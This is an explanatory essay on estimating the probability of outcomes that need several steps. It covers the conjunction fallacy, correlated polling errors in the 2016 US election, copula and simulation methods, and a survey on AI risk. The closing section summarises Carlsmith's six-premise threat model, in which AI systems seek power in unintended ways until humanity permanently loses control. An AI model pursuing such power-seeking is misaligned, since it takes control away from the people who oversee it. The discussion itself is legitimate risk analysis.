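People who think that three 50% steps have a joint probability of 34% will also think that three 40% steps are enough for a joint probability of 25%. The same misunderstanding makes them overestimate the joint probability when they are given the steps, and underestimate the probability of each step when they are given the joint probability.

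Forecasters who break an outcome into steps are often in the second position. Suppose someone correctly senses that a proposal has a 25% chance of becoming law, and she lists three hurdles it must clear. If she picks probabilities that feel consistent with 25%, she may well give the proposal about a 40% chance of clearing each hurdle. The product is 6.4%, roughly a quarter of her original estimate. She can make this error just by underestimating how likely the proposal must be to clear each hurdle for its overall chance to be 25%, even if she accounts for dependence and is willing to use high probabilities.

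This is the most direct experimental support for the multiple-stage fallacy among these studies, but it is limited. Fischhoff's participants had to match a target, whereas a forecaster may judge each step on its own evidence, with no total in mind. The participants were mostly students, and nobody tested more than three steps. One testable prediction from this result is that forecasters who start from an overall impression will assign lower probabilities to the steps than those who research each step separately.

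### When the two answers disagree

The direction of the error depends a good deal on the question. Multiplying cautious estimates for each step tends to give a probability that is too low, whereas judging a vivid story as a whole tends to give one that is too high, because people judge how coherent the story is or stay too close to the probability of one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios in particular favour an outcome that comes about through a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan failing.

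Fischhoff found that people underestimate the chance of outcomes that need only one success. When he asked for the chance that at least one of twelve spinners would land in the black, the average answer was 67%, while people's own estimates for the individual spinners implied 99.6%. A forecaster who guesses the combined chance of many alternative routes to an outcome will probably guess too low. Intuition can therefore make one detailed path look too likely and a collection of minor paths look too unlikely.

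A forecaster can use the disagreement if she writes down a direct estimate before multiplying. If six steps each have a marginal probability of 50%, the product is 1.6%. The joint probability can't exceed 50%, so if her direct estimate was 60%, she has committed the conjunction fallacy or set a step too low. A direct estimate of 20% is possible, but since the first step has a probability of 50%, it requires the other five to have conditional probabilities averaging about 83%. She can then ask whether she would give each later step a probability that high if the earlier ones had gone well. If so, her 50% figures weren't conditional probabilities. Otherwise, her 20% reflected how plausible the story sounded.

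### How the warning can mislead

In an earlier post, *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky drew the usual lesson from the Istanbul experiment, that extra details can make a prediction seem more plausible although they necessarily make it less probable. He invited readers to count the details that their favourite futurist adds. The lesson is right, but Arbital remarks that instances of the multiple-stage fallacy may sound more persuasive to readers who know about the conjunction fallacy. Yudkowsky has the forecaster with a long chain of steps announce, "But you should avoid the Conjunction Fallacy!"

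Adding claims to a prediction is different from listing the steps it requires. A futurist who predicts household robots by 2040, made in Japan and rented by the month, has added two claims, neither of which can raise the probability of the prediction. A sceptic who replies that household robots need better batteries, cheaper motors and a safety licence has added no claims to the prediction, and listing these requirements doesn't make the robots less likely. The conjunction rule implies that the robots can't be more probable than any step they need, but not that they are much less probable. A reader who has learned only that more conditions make an event less likely will tend to assume that they are.

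Readers who know the fallacy also lose a check on the result. When the steps multiply to 1%, someone may feel that the outcome is far more likely than that. The feeling could come from a good story, as with Linda, or from knowing that the calculation ignored other ways to reach the outcome or the tendency of the steps to succeed or fail together. A reader who has learned to treat every such feeling as a bias will dismiss it in both cases.

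The sceptic's steps are also subject to the effect that the warning is about. Tversky and Kahneman note that a lawyer can make a case more persuasive by filling in guesses about motive or method, though each guess can only make the full account less probable. Similarly, an expedition looks more dangerous after someone has described a dozen things that could go wrong, whether or not they are likely. A long chain of steps is also a list of things that could go wrong, and a reader on guard against detailed success stories may not notice that its detail is making failure seem more likely.

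How far people overcorrect after a warning is uncertain. One commenter under the repost of Yudkowsky's essay claimed, citing Yudkowsky but no study, that warned people don't consistently correct too little or too much, but are bad at telling which they have done. The commenter added that people may err toward underconfidence because some communities punish sounding overconfident more than sounding underconfident. In such a community, a 95% estimate for a step is more likely to be challenged than a 70% one, and nobody has to defend the tiny final probability because it came from multiplying the steps.

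## The 2016 general election: polling errors shared across states

A candidate for US president needs 270 of the 538 votes in the Electoral College, and nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to whoever wins there. In November 2016, the forecasters who worked from polls agreed that the most likely result was 323 votes for Hillary Clinton and 215 for Donald Trump. Drew Linzer, who runs the forecasting site Votamatic, explained the error in *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?* (2016). His polling averages had Clinton ahead by 2 points in Florida and North Carolina, 5 in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and 7 in Michigan, but Trump won all five states.

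Those five states were worth 90 electoral votes, and Trump needed 55 of them. No two were worth that much, so he had to carry at least three states in which he was behind. Several combinations of three would have been enough, so the steps weren't fixed as they were in Silver's nomination forecast. But each combination required three upsets, and multiplying their probabilities made it look very unlikely.

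### Three upsets at 20% each

In *Epic Fail?*, published in Chance, the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett gives FiveThirtyEight's probabilities for three of these states on the morning of the election. Trump had a 21.1% chance of winning Michigan, 23.0% for Pennsylvania and 16.5% for Wisconsin. If the three results were independent, his chance of winning all three would be the product, 0.8%, or 1 in 125.

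Suppose instead that the polling errors in the three states have a correlation of 0.75, on a scale where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always move together. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of winning all three is about 9%, or 11 times as high. Each state on its own still has a probability of 20%. The conditional probabilities are what change:

0.2 × 0.60 × 0.74 ≈ 0.09.

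A polling error big enough to give Trump the first state would probably be big enough to give him the others.

Correlation can also hurt the candidate who is behind. In the same example, it lowers the chance of winning at least one of the three states from 49% to 33%, because the upsets tend to come together or not at all. Both effects applied to Trump, who had to win several states against the polls but, once he had Florida and North Carolina, needed only one of Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin.

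Barnett estimated the correlation between states from past elections. Pennsylvania and Wisconsin had voted for the same candidate in 10 of the previous 12 elections. If that rate holds and FiveThirtyEight's figures for the two states are right, Trump's chance of winning both is (0.230 + 0.165 − 2/12)/2 = 11.4%, compared with 3.8% if the results are independent. Barnett assumed that Michigan would vote with the other two whenever they agreed, and he repeated the calculation starting from each pair of states. He estimated that Trump had roughly a 1 in 9 chance of winning all three and a 1 in 3 chance of winning at least one. He acknowledges that the method is rough. Two states can vote the same way for decades because they have similar voters, which is only weak evidence of whether the polls in both will be wrong in the same direction.

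### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Chance differences in who gets polled, called sampling error, typically put the lead in a poll of 1,000 people off by about 3 points. In an average of 16 such polls, this error shrinks to about 0.8 points because errors in opposite directions cancel. Sampling error in Wisconsin is also independent of sampling error in Michigan.

Systematic error comes from something the polls have in common, and averaging doesn't reduce it. If every poll leans 3 points towards Clinton, so does the average of 16 polls or of 1,600. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (Bon, Ballard and Baffour, 2019) divides polling error into a bias shared by all the polls of an election and a variance that differs between polls. Linzer found a sign of shared bias in his own data. When he removed the polls from two firms, which made up 29% of his state polls, and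 ran his model again, the results barely changed.

*An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2023) reports the findings of a committee that the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, set up before the election. National polls did well, missing the margin between Clinton and Trump by 2.2 points on average and overstating Clinton's margin by 1.3 points. The 423 state polls from the last two weeks missed by 5.1 points on average, compared with 3.2 to 4.6 points in the previous four elections, and overstated Clinton's margin by 3.0 points. In 13 battleground states, the average miss was 3.6 points and the overstatement was 2.3.

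The polls' lean towards Clinton varied widely between states. It was 6.5 points in Wisconsin, 5.2 in Ohio, between 4 and 5 in Minnesota, Pennsylvania and North Carolina, and 3.5 in Michigan. It was smaller in Florida, Arizona and Georgia and close to zero in Virginia, while polls in Colorado and Nevada leaned towards Trump. So the errors were shared mostly within a region, which happened to contain the states that decided the election.

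Kennedy and colleagues found good evidence for two causes of polling error that could affect many states at once. The first is that college graduates are more likely to answer polls and favoured Clinton, and many state pollsters didn't correct for having too many of them. The second is that late deciders favoured Trump. About 13% of voters in Wisconsin, Florida and Pennsylvania chose a candidate in the final week, and they favoured Trump by nearly 30 points in Wisconsin and by 17 in the other two. Counting those voters as evenly split would by itself make Clinton's lead about 4 points too high in Wisconsin and 2 points too high in the others. Bon and colleagues report that FiveThirtyEight did split undecided voters evenly, and that there were more of them than usual, at 5.1% of respondents in the last week compared with 3.5% in 2012.

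Forecasters couldn't have subtracted the lean in advance, because its direction changes between elections. In 2000 and 2012, the state polls leaned about 2 points towards the Republican. But forecasters could allow for a lean in either direction. Irizarry (2016), in *Not all forecasters got it wrong*, explains that one election's polls can't reveal the shared bias, but past elections show how much it varies. He thought FiveThirtyEight did better than its rivals because it included a term for this bias.

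### The final forecasts

| Forecaster | Clinton wins | Trump wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FiveThirtyEight | 71% | 29% |
| Votamatic | 88% | 12% |
| Princeton Election Consortium, final post | 93% | 7% |
| Princeton Election Consortium, running figure | 98% to 99% | 1% to 2% |

These forecasters had similar polling averages and expected Clinton to win the same states. Linzer attributes FiveThirtyEight's higher probability of a Trump win to less trust in the polls, which widened the range of possible results in both directions and moved the forecast towards 50%.

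Confidence in a forecast like the last one depends heavily on the polls having no shared error. Quanta Magazine's *The Devil in the Polling Data* (2016) describes two simple models of a state where Clinton led by about 3.5 points. One gives her a 70% chance of winning and the other 99%. If all the polls lean 2 points towards her, the first drops to 59% and the second to 84%. If they lean 4 points, the chances drop to 47% and 37%, so the model that was more confident in Clinton becomes the one more confident in Trump.

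Treating states as independent lowers a trailing candidate's estimated chances much less when the candidate needs few upsets. Barnett simulated the election more than 2,000 times, using polling averages from the website Real Clear Politics and treating the states as independent. Trump won 29% of the simulations, almost exactly FiveThirtyEight's figure. This match does not show that shared errors are unimportant, because Real Clear Politics had Clinton ahead by only 272 to 266, so Trump needed to hold his states and gain just one more.

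### Wang's 93% and 99%

Sam Wang's method at the Princeton Election Consortium had few parts, so it is easy to see where its confidence came from. He described it two days before the election in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* (Wang, 2016). He turned the polls in each state into a probability and combined the states into a distribution of electoral votes. He then calculated the "Meta-Margin", how far all the polls would have to move in the same direction to produce a tie. It stood at 2.6 points for Clinton that day and 2.2 on election day.

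The last step was to estimate how wrong the Meta-Margin might be. Wang assumed a typical error of less than one point, with a distribution that makes extreme errors more likely than a normal distribution does, which gave the 98% to 99% shown on his site. He conceded that 1.1 points was more reasonable, but he thought it improper to change the site's calculation so close to the vote. He used 1.1 points only in his final post, *Final Projections 2016* (Wang, 2016), where it gave 93%.

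Wang's model included shared error but made it too small. Errors specific to one state mostly cancel when the states are combined, so the error that remains in the Meta-Margin is the shared error. He based his estimate on six presidential elections, over which the Meta-Margin had missed by about 0.6 points and the winner had tended to do better than it predicted. The state polls that Kennedy and colleagues reviewed suggest a larger error. Their average lean in the four elections before 2016 was 1.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 2.3 points, for a typical size of about 1.5. This is not quite the quantity Wang needed, but putting 1.5 into his formula with a lead of 2.2 gives Clinton an 88% chance of winning.

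In December, Wang took the blame in a post on the site of the Princeton Election Consortium (2016). He had set the size of the shared polling error when he built the model, when it "seemed like a minor parameter". In the comments he added that the model had assumed a shared error of 3 points months before the election, and that he had made it shrink as the vote approached. That makes sense for changes of mind, since voters have less time left to change theirs, but a flaw in how pollsters find respondents doesn't shrink with time. If he had kept the 3 points to the end, his formula would have given Clinton about a 74% chance of winning.

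Before the 2020 election he explained his mistake again to a New York Times reporter, in an email that he posted on the Princeton Election Consortium site. He had set the shared error below one point, and the actual error was about two. Setting it at two points would have given Clinton a 68% chance, which he thought "seems about right". He changed one line of code so that the shared error could never be less than two points.

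In his formula, a two-point error on a lead of 2.2 gives 82%, not 68%. An error of about 4 points gives 69%. The email also states the lead as 1.1 points, half the 2016 figure. Both differences probably arise because the email's figures refer to each candidate's share of the vote. When one point of the vote moves from Clinton to Trump, the lead changes by two, so a two-point error in vote share is a four-point error in the lead. This would also fit his December 2016 statement that FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty corresponded to about four points.

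Polling errors can exceed even large past ones. In the next presidential election, in 2020, the error in state-level polls was the highest in at least 20 years (AAPOR, 2022).

### Wider errors and linked errors

Wang's remedy, a larger shared error, makes the states move together more. It also makes the result in every state less certain, because he didn't reduce any other error to compensate. Both effects raise the chance of a string of upsets.

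Suppose Trump trails by 2.5 points in each of three states, the polls typically miss by 3 points, and the misses are independent. He then has a 20% chance of winning each state. If the three states also share an error that is typically 3 points, the typical total error rises to 4.2 points, and the errors in any two states have a correlation of 0.5. The table shows the effect of changing only the size of the error, only the correlation, or both.

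| Typical error in each state | Correlation between states | Chance of winning each | Chance of winning all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 points | 0 | 20% | 0.8% |
| 4.2 points | 0 | 28% | 2.1% |
| 3 points | 0.5 | 20% | 5.1% |
| 4.2 points | 0.5 | 28% | 8.8% |

Linking the states' polling errors multiplies the chance of three upsets by about six, and widening the errors multiplies it by about two and a half. The relative size of these effects would differ with other numbers. For a single state, only widening the errors changes the chance of an upset.

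Volkening, Linder and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting elections using compartmental models of infection*, made a similar separation with the real polls of 2016. Their model, adapted from epidemiology, treats undecided voters as people who can catch a disease, and the intentions to vote Democratic and Republican as two infections that spread within and between states. They fitted the rates of spread to a year of polls, treating twelve swing states individually and grouping the rest into one reliably Republican and one reliably Democratic block.

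To represent uncertainty, they added random noise to each state's voting intentions throughout the year and simulated 10,000 elections. They chose the strength of the noise so that the range of results in each swing state was about as wide as FiveThirtyEight's. In the first version, the noise in each state was independent, and Trump won about 5% of the simulations. In the second, they correlated the noise between similar states but kept its strength the same, and he won about 21%. The width of the errors hardly changed, so nearly all of the increase came from the correlation.

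They measured similarity by demographics. For each simulated election they picked one of three characteristics at random: the share of residents who are Black, the share who are Hispanic, or the share of adults without a college education. The correlation between two states was the smaller share divided by the larger. If 10% of one state's residents are Hispanic and 20% of another's, the correlation is 0.5.

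In an earlier version, the team put one file in the wrong order, so the model linked states using other states' demographics. Correcting the mistake gave similar results, and Volkening and colleagues concluded that the presence of correlation matters more than which states it links. Their measure may partly explain this, because the share of adults without a college education is large everywhere. States with shares of 65% and 70% get a correlation of 0.93, so nearly any two states are strongly linked on that characteristic. Wang similarly thought that moving every state by the same amount was enough to predict the national winner, although detailed links between states helped predict individual states.

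The 21% shows how far a forecast can move when the only change is whether the errors are linked. It is not an independent test of FiveThirtyEight's forecast, because the team knew the result and took the width of the errors from FiveThirtyEight.

### Comparison with the nomination forecast

In both the Republican primary and the general election, a shared factor linked the things Trump needed to go right. Silver's "six stages of doom" estimate for the primary had no explicit link between the stages, but his general-election model linked the states and gave Trump a better chance than the other main forecasts did.

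The general-election forecasters' errors came from the size they chose for the shared polling error. They could estimate that size from past elections, whereas Silver in August 2015 had no comparable record of candidates passing or failing his stages. They chose it once and their models updated every state accordingly, so they didn't have to imagine what success in one state would imply for the next. The models also included every route to victory, since they counted every combination of states that reached 270 electoral votes. The 99% forecast shows that the problem wasn't reluctance to give extreme probabilities.

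Trump's victory was 14 to 29 times as probable under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under the Princeton site's running figure, so it is strong evidence against the Princeton figure. It was only about 2.4 times as probable as under Votamatic's forecast, so it is weak evidence about whether FiveThirtyEight's 71% or Votamatic's 88% was the better forecast for Clinton.

Results in individual states are weaker evidence about the accuracy of a forecast's ranges than the same number of independent results would be. Irizarry compared FiveThirtyEight's ranges with the results in 16 competitive states and found one result outside its range. He first took these for 95% ranges, which should miss about one result in 20, but later learned that they were 80% ranges, which should miss about three in 16. One miss might therefore suggest that the ranges were too wide. But if one polling error moved most of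 those states together, the 16 results provide only a few independent tests.

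## Modelling dependence with shared factors and correlated sampling

If a forecaster can name an unobserved condition that affects several steps in a chain, she can treat the steps as the 2016 election models treated the states. Statisticians call such a condition a shared or latent factor.

### Drawing the shared factor once per run

Suppose some villagers want to buy their local pub. The owner has to accept their offer (80%), and they have to raise the money (60%), find someone to run the place (50%) and get the council's permission for a kitchen (30%). These are marginal probabilities, and their product is 7.2%. But if most of the village backs the plan, all four steps become more likely. Correlated sampling allows for this with a simulation:

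1. List the conditions that would affect several steps. Here there is one, the strength of local support.
2. Give each condition a distribution. Support could run from very weak to very strong, with most of the probability in the middle.
3. Write each step's probability as a function of the conditions, so that it averages out to the step's marginal probability.
4. In each run, draw the conditions once, work out the four probabilities from that draw, and then decide each step at random.
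5. Repeat this thousands of times and count the runs in which every step succeeds.

The fourth instruction matters most. If the program drew a new level of support for every step, each step would still succeed as often as it should, but the joint probability would return to 7.2%.

Estimating the probability of a rare outcome by counting successes takes many runs. If the joint probability is 0.1%, only about ten runs in 10,000 will succeed, and the count could easily be off by a third. A better method is to multiply the four probabilities in each run and average the products, without simulating whether each step succeeds. This gives the same answer on average with less noise.

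The earlier two-world example is the simplest case because the shared factor has only two possible values. In the uniform-prior example, the shared factor is the unknown success rate.

### The one-factor Gaussian copula

A copula describes how several quantities depend on each other without changing their marginal probabilities. The one-factor Gaussian copula uses a shared factor, z, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each step has a hidden score, equal to √ρ times z plus √(1 − ρ) times its own independent draw from the same distribution. A step succeeds if its score passes a threshold, which the forecaster sets to match the step's marginal probability. Any two scores then have a correlation of ρ.

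For a given z, step i has the probability

pᵢ(z) = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) + √ρ × z) / √(1 − ρ) ),

where pᵢ is its marginal probability, Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of that function. Once z is fixed, the steps are independent, so their probabilities can be multiplied. The joint probability is the average of that product over all values of z:

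P(all steps) = ∫ p₁(z) × p₂(z) × p₃(z) × p₄(z) × φ(z) dz,

where φ is the normal density.

With ρ = 0.3 in the pub example, if local support is one standard deviation above average, the four steps have probabilities of 95%, 83%, 74% and 51%, and the villagers have a 30% chance of success. If support is one standard deviation below average, the probabilities are 64%, 36%, 26% and 10%, and the chance of success is 0.6%. Averaged over all levels of support, the chance of success is 14%.

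| Correlation between scores | Chance that all four steps succeed | Share of that chance from the less supportive half of cases | Share from the most supportive sixth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7.2% | 50% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 14% | 8% | 54% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 3% | 58% |

However strongly the steps are correlated, the chance of success cannot exceed 30%, the marginal probability of getting permission for the kitchen. At a correlation of 0.6, the villagers succeed 77% of the time in the sixth of cases with the most local support and about 1% of the time in the half with the least. The forecast now depends mostly on local support, so the villagers would learn more by knocking on doors than by studying planning law more closely.

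The correlation between scores is higher than the correlation between the yes-or-no results. For two 50% steps, a score correlation of 0.6 means the second step has a 70% chance once the first has succeeded, and the results have a correlation of only 0.41. A forecaster can use this to choose the score correlation, ρ. If she thinks success at one 50% step would raise the chance of success at another to 60%, ρ should be about 0.3. If she thinks it would raise that chance to 70%, ρ should be about 0.6.

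Some steps can depend on the factor more than others. If each step has its own weight w in place of √ρ, and √(1 − w²) in place of √(1 − ρ), the correlation between two steps' scores is the product of their weights. A factor that hurts one step and helps another, such as the drug's strength in the earlier example, can have a negative weight for the first and a positive weight for the second.

### The mean of a product and the product of means

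The same mathematics applies when a forecaster is unsure about the step probabilities themselves. Suppose she trusts two experts equally. One gives two steps 10% each and the other gives them 90% each. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. But the first expert's own joint probability is 1% and the second's is 81%, which average to 41%. In general,

mean of (X × Y) = mean of X × mean of Y + covariance of X and Y.

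The covariance is positive when high values of X tend to go with high values of Y. Here it is 0.16, the difference between 41% and 25%.

If she picked an expert at random for each step separately, she would get 1%, 9%, 9% and 81% equally often, which average 25%. So uncertainty about the inputs, however wide, doesn't change the mean as long as the inputs vary independently. Sampling the inputs independently makes the mean too low if they really rise and fall together, and too high if they move in opposite directions.

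The geometric mean is unaffected by the dependence that raises the arithmetic mean from 25% to 41%. The experts' own joint probabilities, 1% and 81%, have a geometric mean of 9% (the square root of their product), and so do the four values from independent picks. The two results match because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and the average of a sum doesn't depend on how the terms are paired.

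### "Dissolving" AI risk

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), the health economist Froolow applied independent sampling to forecasts of AI catastrophe. Froolow entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if people invent artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most tasks).

Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginal experts. He asked them for the probability of each of six steps towards an out-of-control AGI causing a catastrophe, given the steps before it. The steps were adapted from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The average answers ranged from 57% to 97%, and multiplying them gave 18.7%. When he asked for the probability of catastrophe directly, the average was 23.2%.

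He then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to explain why people see no sign of alien civilizations. His program made 5,000 synthetic forecasts, each by picking one survey answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplying the six probabilities. It picked each answer independently, so the first probability in a forecast could come from a pessimist and the second from an optimist.

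The synthetic forecasts averaged 1.6%. Just over half were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or more. Froolow concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. He explained that low draws reduce the product more than high draws can make up for. For example, four draws of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1%, and a sixth draw of 100% does not change the product.

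That is true of the typical synthetic forecast but not of the mean. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of odds, found by averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability. The simple mean of the same 5,000 forecasts was 9.65%. One reader pointed out in the comments that this figure didn't need a simulation, because with independent draws it has to approach the product of the simple means for each step, which Froolow calculated as 9.74%.

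Another reader objected to mixing respondents' answers across steps. Suppose one person gives 10% to each of six steps and another gives 99% to each. Their joint probabilities are one in a million and 94%, which average to 47%. Picking one person's answer at random for each step gives a mean of 2.6%, and taking the geometric mean of their joint odds gives 0.4%. Mixing their answers assumes that each person is right about a random half of the steps, but their disagreement more likely comes from different views of the world. If both start with equal weight and the first step happens, the person who gave it 99% should then get 91% of the weight.

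A third reader suggested checking whether this mattered by multiplying each respondent's own answers. Froolow did so:

| How the answers were combined | Simple mean | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picked separately for each step | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Mixing the respondents cut the simple mean almost in half but barely changed the geometric mean, as expected. Missing answers also make the two rows differ slightly. Most of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore doesn't come from the random sampling. Even with each respondent's answers kept together, the geometric mean is only 2.3%, because a few people gave extremely low probabilities. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step raised the geometric mean to about 7%.

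Froolow conceded that his method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", but he didn't find much correlation between people's answers to different steps. A count he gave in the comments suggests there was some. The 42 respondents gave 19 answers below 10%, and three people gave at least three of these each. If the 19 answers had been spread at random across people and steps, we would expect only about 0.3 such people.

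Readers also disputed the choice of average. Some defended the geometric mean of odds as a good default for combining forecasts, and it has done well in tests on real questions. But one reader quoted an argument for that default under which the simple mean is the better choice when the forecasts come from models that can't all be true. In Froolow's results, 7.6% of the synthetic forecasts put the risk above 35%. If each is a possible world, those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35 = 2.7%, so the total risk can't be 1.6%.

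The comparison with aliens explains part of the disagreement. If a coin flip decided between ten billion civilizations and none, the average would be five billion, but there would be a 50% chance of none. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord wanted the chance of none, so the average number was misleading for their purpose. Froolow was already estimating a probability. If a coin flip decides whether the risk is 3% or 33%, the chance of catastrophe is the average, 18%.

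His interest in the spread of the forecasts is easier to defend. In a reply, he imagined a neighbourhood where a house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. If one bad electrician wired some of the houses, those may have a 50% risk and the others 1%, so an owner should find out who did the wiring. But this argument works only if the spread reflects facts that someone could discover. The 42 answers show only how much people disagree, since someone certain of a 50% risk and someone torn between 1% and 99% would give the same answer.

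### Rank correlation and Bayesian networks

Froolow could have preserved the dependence by sampling whole respondents. A forecaster who has only a separate distribution for each uncertain input needs another way to link the inputs. Iman and Conover developed one for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Risk Methodology for Geologic Disposal of Radioactive Waste* and published it in a statistics journal in 1982. According to SAS's *Simulate correlated variables by using the Iman-Conover transformation* (2021), their method approximately produces the desired correlation and leaves each input's distribution unchanged.

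The program draws, say, 10,000 values for each input and puts them in columns. It builds a second table of the same size from artificial scores that have the desired correlation, then reorders each column of sampled values to match the ranks in the corresponding column of scores. Each column still holds the same numbers, but high values in one tend to share a row with high values in another. Multiplying across each row and averaging the results gives the mean of the product.

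The method cannot always match the target correlations exactly, so the manual for *cornode*, a program that uses it, tells users to check the final correlations. Some targets are also contradictory. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62. A forecaster who guesses each pair separately can easily choose correlations that are inconsistent in this way, which is why the aggregate documentation's *The Iman-Conover Method* recommends checking an estimated correlation matrix before using it.

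A Bayesian network is a diagram with an arrow from each condition or step to whatever it directly affects. Each item has a table of probabilities, with a row for every combination of states of the items that point to it. In the pub example, local support would point to all four steps, and an arrow from the money to the manager could show that a funded pub attracts better applicants. A single correlation can't separate that effect from the effect of shared support. The network can also be used to reason from a step back to its causes. If the villagers raise the money quickly, the probability that support is strong goes up, which raises the probabilities of the other steps.

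The drawback of modelling dependence is the number of judgments it requires. A complete description of ten yes-or-no steps takes 1,023 probabilities. If the steps depend only on one shared factor with three levels, 32 are enough, but a step that depends directly on four others needs 16 probabilities of its own.

### Correlation matrices in election models

Election forecasters have much more data than the villagers, but they still have to assume part of the dependence. *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning* (Broderick, Gelman and colleagues, 2021) describes the forecast that Gelman, a statistician, helped The Economist build for the 2020 US election. The model needed a correlation for every pair of states, 1,225 in all, and the team had far too little data to estimate them without strong assumptions. Some of its first choices were flawed, which the team noticed from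 implausible ranges in the forecast, in some cases only after publication. It had to relaunch the model and explain the changes publicly.

The model is Bayesian, so it updates a prior distribution on the polls. It doesn't update the correlations, because the correlation matrix is a fixed input, as *Variance Deltas for Visualizing and Explaining Posterior Uncertainty* (2026) describes. Forecasters construct the matrix beforehand from facts about the states. *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (2021), which tests variants of the model on the 2016 polls, lists past election results, racial makeup and education among these facts.

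Han, Gelman and Vehtari (2026), in *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling*, explain the construction and test what it does. The forecasters first correlate the states by their voting history, racial composition, education, age, urbanization and share of white evangelicals, and set any negative correlation to zero. They then blend the result, R, with a matrix R₁ that treats all pairs of states alike, which represents a uniform national swing:

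λR + (1 − λ)R₁, with λ = 3/4.

If a uniform swing means a correlation of 1, two states with a demographic correlation of 0.4 get a combined correlation of 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.55. The forecasters chose the 3/4 weight, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has systematically validated this way of building the matrix.

To see how much the choice matters, they varied λ between 0.51 and 0.99 using the polls available two weeks before the 2016 election. With more weight on demographics, the states moved in partly separate clusters and the simulated electoral votes spread out with fatter tails, while more weight on the national swing made the results much more concentrated. This is surprising, since a stronger link between steps usually makes extreme results more common. One possible reason is that polls from every state help to estimate a movement that all the states share, which reduces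 the uncertainty about it.

Han and colleagues also tested the model's assumption that the shared polling error is zero on average. Changing the expected error by the equivalent of a shift from 50% to about 51% support reallocated a substantial number of electoral votes. A forecast such as an 80% chance of victory therefore depends heavily on that assumption.

They also inserted an invented poll of 800 people into one state at a time, with a result 5 points from the model's forecast. The poll moved the forecast more in states that resemble many others, and states with stronger links passed more of the change on to other states. A mistake in one state's data would therefore also spread to other states through the correlation matrix.

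### Limits

For a chain of one-off events, there is no record like past elections from which to build the correlation matrix. Nobody can measure the correlation between an owner accepting an offer and a council approving a kitchen, because each will happen once or not at all. A forecaster can at best state a plausible range. For the pub, correlations from 0 to 0.6 give overall probabilities from 7% to 21%, and reporting that range is more honest than reporting any single number inside it.

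A model can match the correlation between every pair of steps and still give the wrong joint probability. In the earlier two-world example, each of six steps has a marginal probability of 36.5%, which rises to 47% once any one other step has succeeded. A Gaussian copula with a score correlation of about 0.26 reproduces both figures, but it gives all six steps a joint probability of 2.5%, when the right answer is 7.4%. The copula assumes that conditions vary smoothly around an average, so it makes very favourable conditions rarer than in the two-world model, where one world in ten is favourable to every step. A forecaster who believes in a distinct scenario of that kind should include it explicitly in the model.

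The problem is worse for rare events. If two events each have a probability of 0.1% and their scores have a correlation of 0.6, the occurrence of one raises the probability of the other only to about 9%. If half of each event's probability came from a common cause that always produces both, it would rise to about 50%.

Adding correlation also introduces error if the forecaster's probabilities already allow for it. In the pub example with a correlation of 0.3, the conditional probabilities of the four steps are 80%, 64%, 61% and 45%, and their product is the correct 14%. If she enters them in the copula as though they were marginal probabilities, with the same correlation, she gets 23%, because the model raises the probabilities of the later steps a second time for the success of the earlier ones. Before adding a shared factor, she has to know whether each number assumes that the earlier steps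 succeeded. If she didn't record this, she can check whether she believes the conditional probabilities that the model implies.

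## A six-premise estimate of AI catastrophe

The survey behind *'Dissolving' AI Risk* used the steps from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report Joe Carlsmith wrote as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI safety. Carlsmith estimated the chance that by 2070 people will lose control of AI systems and suffer an existential catastrophe as a result. He defines such a catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

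The systems he worries about outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would let them do. He calls them APS systems, for advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness. His argument has six premises:

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
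| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
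| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He doubts the second premise mainly because collections of specialised systems might do the work without any of them planning like an agent. On the third, he thinks regulation, liability and fear of a backlash would discourage people from deploying systems they didn't trust, and that testing would expose many faults. On the fifth, he points out that $1 trillion of damage is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, far short of humans losing control.

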